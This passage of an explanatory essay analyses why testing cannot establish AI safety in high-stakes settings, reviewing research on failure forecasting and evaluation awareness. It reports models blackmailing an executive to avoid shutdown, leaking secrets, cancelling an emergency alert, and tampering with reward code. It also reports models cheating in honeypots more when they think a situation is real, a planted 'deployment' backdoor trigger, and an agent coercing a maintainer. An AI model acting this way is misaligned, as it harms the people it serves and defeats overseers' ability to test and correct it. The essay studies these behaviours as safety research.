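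The figures depend heavily on the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. For Olmo-3-7B the figure was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge wrongly flags fewer than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The judge may make more mistakes on other models.

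Small changes in wording can matter as much as repetition. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. The lower figure is uncertain, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability that small. But the rewordings with the highest estimates did quickly produce harmful answers in ordinary sampling.

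A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe, so a test set needs many wordings of each request. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst case among the remaining 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can forecast new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence that the method can forecast new requests.

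### Rare cases and new kinds of case

The rule of three, the straight-line forecast and importance sampling all estimate risk for a particular mix of queries. Software engineers call the mix of demands placed on a system in use its operational profile, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The same model can fail at different rates for two groups of people who ask it different things.

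*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix can matter. It estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers that waste computing. The method, which needs only a model's answers, repeatedly keeps the prompts with the longest answers and searches for similar prompts. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach the top one in 1,000.

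Eshra and colleagues created the prompts by using another language model to convert random numbers into text. When they used a different model for this conversion, the estimated probabilities changed substantially. They therefore present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

If a rare failure comes from the same mix of queries as the tests, more testing or a better forecast can eventually reveal how likely it is. But a new kind of query can cause failures at a rate unrelated to the test results. Suppose one real query in a million belongs to a new kind of attack that succeeds half the time, and the test set includes none. The two sets of queries would look almost identical in a statistical comparison, yet a billion real queries would include 1,000 attacks, about 500 of which would succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally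 that, however similar two mixes are by two common measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough.

They also changed the mix of prompts in the password game, testing only the mildest kind and using the others in deployment, which more than quadrupled the squared forecast error. Training the model with the same mismatch reduced the error about as much as before, but this required samples of the deployment prompts, which nobody has for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

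A forecast can fail even with the right mix of queries if the tests differ from real use in some other way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the full results of OpenAI's replayed conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error remained when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, so the queries were not the main cause. The simulated tools and settings differed from the real ones. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

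That finding suggests that ordinary use changes slowly enough for recent conversations to be a good guide. They may be a worse guide to people who change their methods in response to the model, a case that Jones and colleagues did not test. OpenAI also warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model.

Developers look for new kinds of failure through red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke one. Red-teaming can find failures that random testing would miss, but like the search that turned Hurricane Fiona towards the US coast, it does not show how often they would occur. Jones and colleagues suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries after release, so that developers can update the forecast as the mix of queries changes.

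## AI behaviour in high-stakes situations that tests cannot reproduce

Developers can add newly discovered kinds of attack on a language model to their tests, but they cannot safely give the model a real chance to cause a disaster. They can test whether it would sabotage a simulated power grid, but it might behave differently with a real one. Some researchers conclude that tests cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe in the situations where its failure would do the most harm.

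### The argument in four steps

1. Developers can test a system only where they could survive its failure.
2. Some deployments will give capable systems real chances to do irreversible harm.
3. A system may behave differently when such a chance is real.
4. Good test results therefore do not establish that the system is safe in those deployments.

The conclusion is about evidence, so the argument can hold even for a system that would behave well. The third step has a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. The test results were therefore weak evidence of how the cars performed on the road.

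In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that the central difficulty is that developers "can't safely and directly test" whether they have succeeded. A direct test would give the system a real opportunity to seize control, which would be dangerous. A simulation avoids that danger but is only an indirect test. This difficulty arises only when safety depends on the system turning down harmful options available to it. If a system cannot do serious harm, its motivations matter much less.

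In the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that engineers can learn from their failures only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but that their methods have to work after that point. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

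The book's conclusion goes much further than step four and predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods. A review in Lawfare points out that this prediction also depends on how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a badly motivated system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The four steps don't require superhuman AI or a risk of extinction, and would apply to an agent that could destroy a hospital's records and their backups.

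### Stakes that rise gradually

Developers rarely go directly from a harmless chatbot to a system that runs a power grid, so they may be able to learn along the way. Suppose a system's responsibilities grow in ten steps, and each step has a 1% chance of bringing out a new dangerous behaviour. A developer who jumps straight to the last step faces a combined risk of about 10%. If the developer pauses after each step and fixes whatever goes wrong, the risk at the last step is only 1%.

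A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that moving continuously between the two periods "does not change the need to generalize across them". The example supports this, because the last step still has to work without a rehearsal, but it also shows that small steps can cut the risk by a factor of ten.

Gradual deployment protects well against ordinary faults but offers little protection against a system whose behaviour depends on whether anyone could still stop it. An ordinary fault, such as misreading an unusual instruction, is about as likely to appear at one step as at another. But a system that holds back until harmful action would succeed will behave well at the first nine of ten steps and badly at the last, however small the steps are.

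The word "first" in "first really dangerous try" can also mislead, because one success is not enough. A tiny chance of harm at each opportunity adds up over many of them, just as a tiny chance of a harmful answer adds up over many queries.

### Opportunities for real harm

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as email and a web browser, already bring the second step closer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where agents may work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

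In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Claude Mythos 5.1 acting against its developer's intentions as "low rather than very low". The company's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and risks, attributes the higher rating to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

A deployer can still decide not to create a dangerous opportunity. The second step is a forecast about what companies and governments will do, and it holds only as long as they keep giving agents more access.

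### Similar situations and how a network groups them

Many situations in which an AI could do serious harm resemble harmless ones. A model that has learned to leave a test database alone unless it has permission may leave a hospital's database alone for the same reason.

Going from refusing to steal $100 to refusing to steal $100 million is extrapolation, because the second case is more extreme than any in training. Going from a simulated theft of $100 million to a real one is closer to translocation, because only the setting is new. Training on cyclones in one ocean helped FourCastNet with cyclones in another, but training on mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure did not. Training on one situation may therefore fail to carry over to another that an engineer considers similar, if the network does not treat the two as similar.

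In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI system only has to reject options for what he calls rogue behaviour, and need not share humanity's long-term aims. It should reject them much as an honest person rules out stealing before weighing the consequences. It also has to do this only on the dangerous inputs it meets, rather than on every input anyone could imagine. Carlsmith compares the problem to making image classifiers robust, which is difficult but can be studied by experiment.

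This seems right but incomplete, and it makes the requirement much easier to meet. However, image classifiers are a mixed precedent. They cope with most new photographs, but researchers can still fool them with changes too small for people to notice. An agent also partly determines its own inputs. If it searches a company's files for a way round an obstacle, it will come across options that no tester wrote down. Carlsmith accepts that his reply does not answer every standard concern.

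### What carries over from narrow training

Developers hope that a trained disposition such as honesty will carry over to situations outside the training data. Training on a wider range of situations helps by ruling out more of the motivations that could have produced the same good behaviour. But several experiments show that training on narrow data can unexpectedly change a model's behaviour in other situations.

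In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class. The model had apparently learned the intent behind the code and applied it elsewhere.

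This result supports the hope that dispositions carry over, since good ones may spread as readily as bad ones. But it shows that developers cannot easily tell from the training data which disposition a model will learn. In another variant, the examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a marker with the word "deployment". This model gave harmful answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so testers who did not know about the marker would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers planted this dependence on purpose, so the experiment shows only that a model can behave this way, not how often ordinary training has the same effect.

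*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment close to the cyclone test, in which researchers trained a model on mild cases of misbehaviour and tested it on a more serious one. The training tasks rewarded minor dishonesty, such as flattering a user's political views or altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. It tampered with this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The misbehaviour carried over to the serious case, but so rarely that a tester running 500 trials would have had only an even chance of seeing it.

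This design could not settle the third step completely. Researchers can withhold the most serious simulated cases from training and test on those, as Sun and colleagues did with Category 5 cyclones. But those cyclones were real events recorded in the archive, while the most serious test for an AI system would still be a simulation.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the best-known study of high-stakes behaviour, tested 16 models from several developers. Each played Alex, an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, Alex's inbox reveals that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Alex down at five o'clock that day. In the espionage scenario, a supposed rival company asks for confidential defence blueprints.

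The researchers varied two conditions. In some runs, emails announced that a new model would replace Alex. In some runs, the researchers gave Alex a goal, such as serving American interests, and the company then changed direction and acted against it. They never instructed Alex to do harm, but they closed off the harmless alternatives. For instance, the emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the board was unreachable.

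Each figure in the table is the share of 100 runs in which the model blackmailed the executive or leaked the blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
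| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When they faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, the 16 models did no harm in either scenario, apart from one leak by Llama 4 Maverick. The threats and conflicts therefore caused the harmful behaviour, rather than access to secrets alone.

The table also shows that a good result in one scenario is a poor guide to behaviour in another. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick look equally safe in the middle column, but GPT-4.1 blackmailed in four-fifths of the runs once it also had a conflicting goal, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints in almost half the runs of the espionage scenario. A small addition to the first blackmail prompt raised Llama's rate from zero to 12%. All three columns come from simulations, so a gap between tests and reality cannot explain these differences.

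In a higher-stakes scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cause the executive's death by cancelling the alert to the emergency services. The researchers call this setup extremely contrived, and they left out models that cancelled alerts more than 1% of the time without any motive. Seven of the remaining ten models cancelled the alert less often than they had blackmailed the executive under the same threat and goal conflict. GPT-4.5's rate fell from 67% to 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65% to zero. But DeepSeek-R1's rose from 79% to 94%, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Grok 3 Beta also rose. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ in more than their stakes, but it doesn't support a general rule that models become more careful as the possible harm grows.

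Explicit prohibitions helped only partly. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%.

These percentages are not estimates of how often models would misbehave in real companies. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to do harm. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), they acknowledged that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. At the time, they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

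By 2026 there was at least one real case of coercion by an AI agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's code contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The paper also reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. However, tests lose some of their value as evidence once they are published, since a newer model may do well on them because it has become safer or because it recognises a famous scenario.

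### When a model says that the scenario is real

The Anthropic study included one attempt to measure the third step directly. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
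| No clear statement | 13.8% | not reported |

The model resorted to blackmail about eight times as often when it stated that the scenario was real. If these statements reflect what drives its actions, tests that it recognises as tests will understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign which runs the model would treat as real, so some other feature of its reasoning may have led it both to call the scenario real and to blackmail. They also stress that a model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

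The question also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. The first two rows of the table amount to about 80 cases of blackmail. Even if the model had also blackmailed in every run without a clear statement, the overall rate would have been 30%, far below the 86% and 96% in the runs without the question. The rate among runs that the model called real was also well below those figures. The researchers suggest that a model that isn't asked may assume its situation is real. Alternatively, any prompt to think about the situation may make blackmail less likely.

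### Evaluation awareness in late 2026

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so developers now also look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the figures for Anthropic's latest models. In the company's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice.

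Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A short calculation shows how much such awareness could distort a test. Let w be the share of test cases that the model recognises and acts on, and let R be the rate of misbehaviour over all test cases. If the model never misbehaves in the cases it recognises, the rate in the others is

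$$\frac{R}{1-w}.$$

If the model recognises 43% of tests, the implied misbehaviour rate when it does not recognise a test is 1.75 times the measured rate. An audit that found misbehaviour in 1% of cases would then imply a rate of 1.75%, a smaller correction than the 43% figure might suggest. The factor would be 10 at 90% recognition and 100 at 99%.

The correction assumes that the unrecognised cases resemble real use. This is least likely for the most extreme scenarios, because they are hard to simulate convincingly. If a model recognises every simulated power-grid attack and no simulated spreadsheet error, an average of 43% hides that its behaviour in the simulated attacks is no evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

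The distortion could also go the other way, since a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do in a real one. In cheema's view, the system card contains almost no information about the direction or size of the effect. Lynch and colleagues also found no simple pattern. They ran one of their scenarios 20 times per model. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, while no model from another developer did so in more than two. It was also the only model that often secretly interfered with its task, but it did this about equally often whether or not it mentioned a test.

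The cleanest way to measure how a cue affects a model's behaviour is to change only that cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test on Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, in a honeypot, a test environment that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

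In peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third of the rate of the next-best model. This low rate may partly reflect a better ability to recognise honeypots, not just greater honesty. On an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 did cheat, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5.

The author calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative, and tested the added line in only one environment. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well rather than as information about a test. Still, this comparison is stronger evidence on the third step than the one in the blackmail study, because the experimenter controlled the cue. It suggests the problem has grown with a recent model, at least for cheating.

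Bengio and an international group of experts reach a similar judgement about testing in general in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's risks after release.

### Safety cases and what a system cannot do

Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have long had to justify systems that they cannot test to destruction. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards around it would prevent one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could.

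An inability argument avoids most of the problem. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer lists the ways the model could cause serious harm, breaks each into tasks, and tests the model on similar or easier tasks. If the model fails these even with good tools and instructions, it should also fail at the real attack. Such a test can be safe and fairly direct, because breaking into a copy of a system is about as hard as breaking into the original. The argument assumes that the model tries its best in the test.

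Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 includes arguments of this kind. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also found the model much less capable at AI research than its own researchers and engineers. However, the model was the most capable at cybersecurity that the company had released.

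Arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm thus stop holding as models improve, in one field after another. The remaining argument is that a capable system will choose not to do harm, which tests cannot check directly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from the newest model's motivations is still low. But he describes judgements about such risk categories as "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data but has no fixed rule for turning it into a rating. Hurricane modellers also have few extreme cases, but they can check winds and damage separately, whereas a language model's motivations are much harder to isolate and check.

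### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. This can be simple for the river-flow LSTM, since anyone with the weights can calculate the highest flow it could predict. If researchers understood a language model equally well, they could perhaps show that no input would lead it to take a catastrophic option, without having to give it a real one.

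That goal is still far off. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining networks by breaking them down into understandable parts, according to Lindsey's December 2026 update for the team. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

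One of the more practical tools turns a network's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first describes in words a list of numbers from inside the network under study, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description carries more information about the numbers.

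Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without writing this down. They confirmed their findings with other methods. This check matters because the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

Such tools can strengthen a safety case by showing which test results to discount. If a model behaves well and its internal activity shows no sign that it recognised a test, the result is stronger evidence than good behaviour alone. But the tools can read only the activity that an input produces. When testers supply a simulated opportunity, they learn how the network processes a simulation, and they still have to infer what it would do with a real opportunity. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses methods of this kind to monitor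 models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Staged release and limits of use

Developers can also release a system in stages. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic launched one model in two versions in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass queries on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. It removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5, which it first released to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. By November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version.

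The company designed these stages mainly to prevent misuse by people. They also provide experience of real use that no simulation can match, but mostly in ordinary situations. A rare opportunity for irreversible harm may never come up in the first stage, just as a rare failure may never appear in a large test. Vetting users may not keep the stakes low either, because trusted organisations may have the most important systems to protect.

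Developers or users can also limit how a system is used, to try to make sure that it never has a dangerous opportunity, rather than predict how it would behave with one. For example, an agent might be able to draft payments but not send them, or to edit a copy of a database but not the original. This removes the second step of the argument for that deployment, so the safety case has to show only that the limit holds.

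It is hard to know which permissions create a dangerous opportunity. Alex could read a company's email and send messages without approval, which are ordinary permissions for an office assistant. The opportunity for blackmail came from what the emails happened to contain, so a list of permitted actions would not have revealed it. Anthropic's researchers therefore advised caution about any role that combines access to sensitive information with little human oversight.
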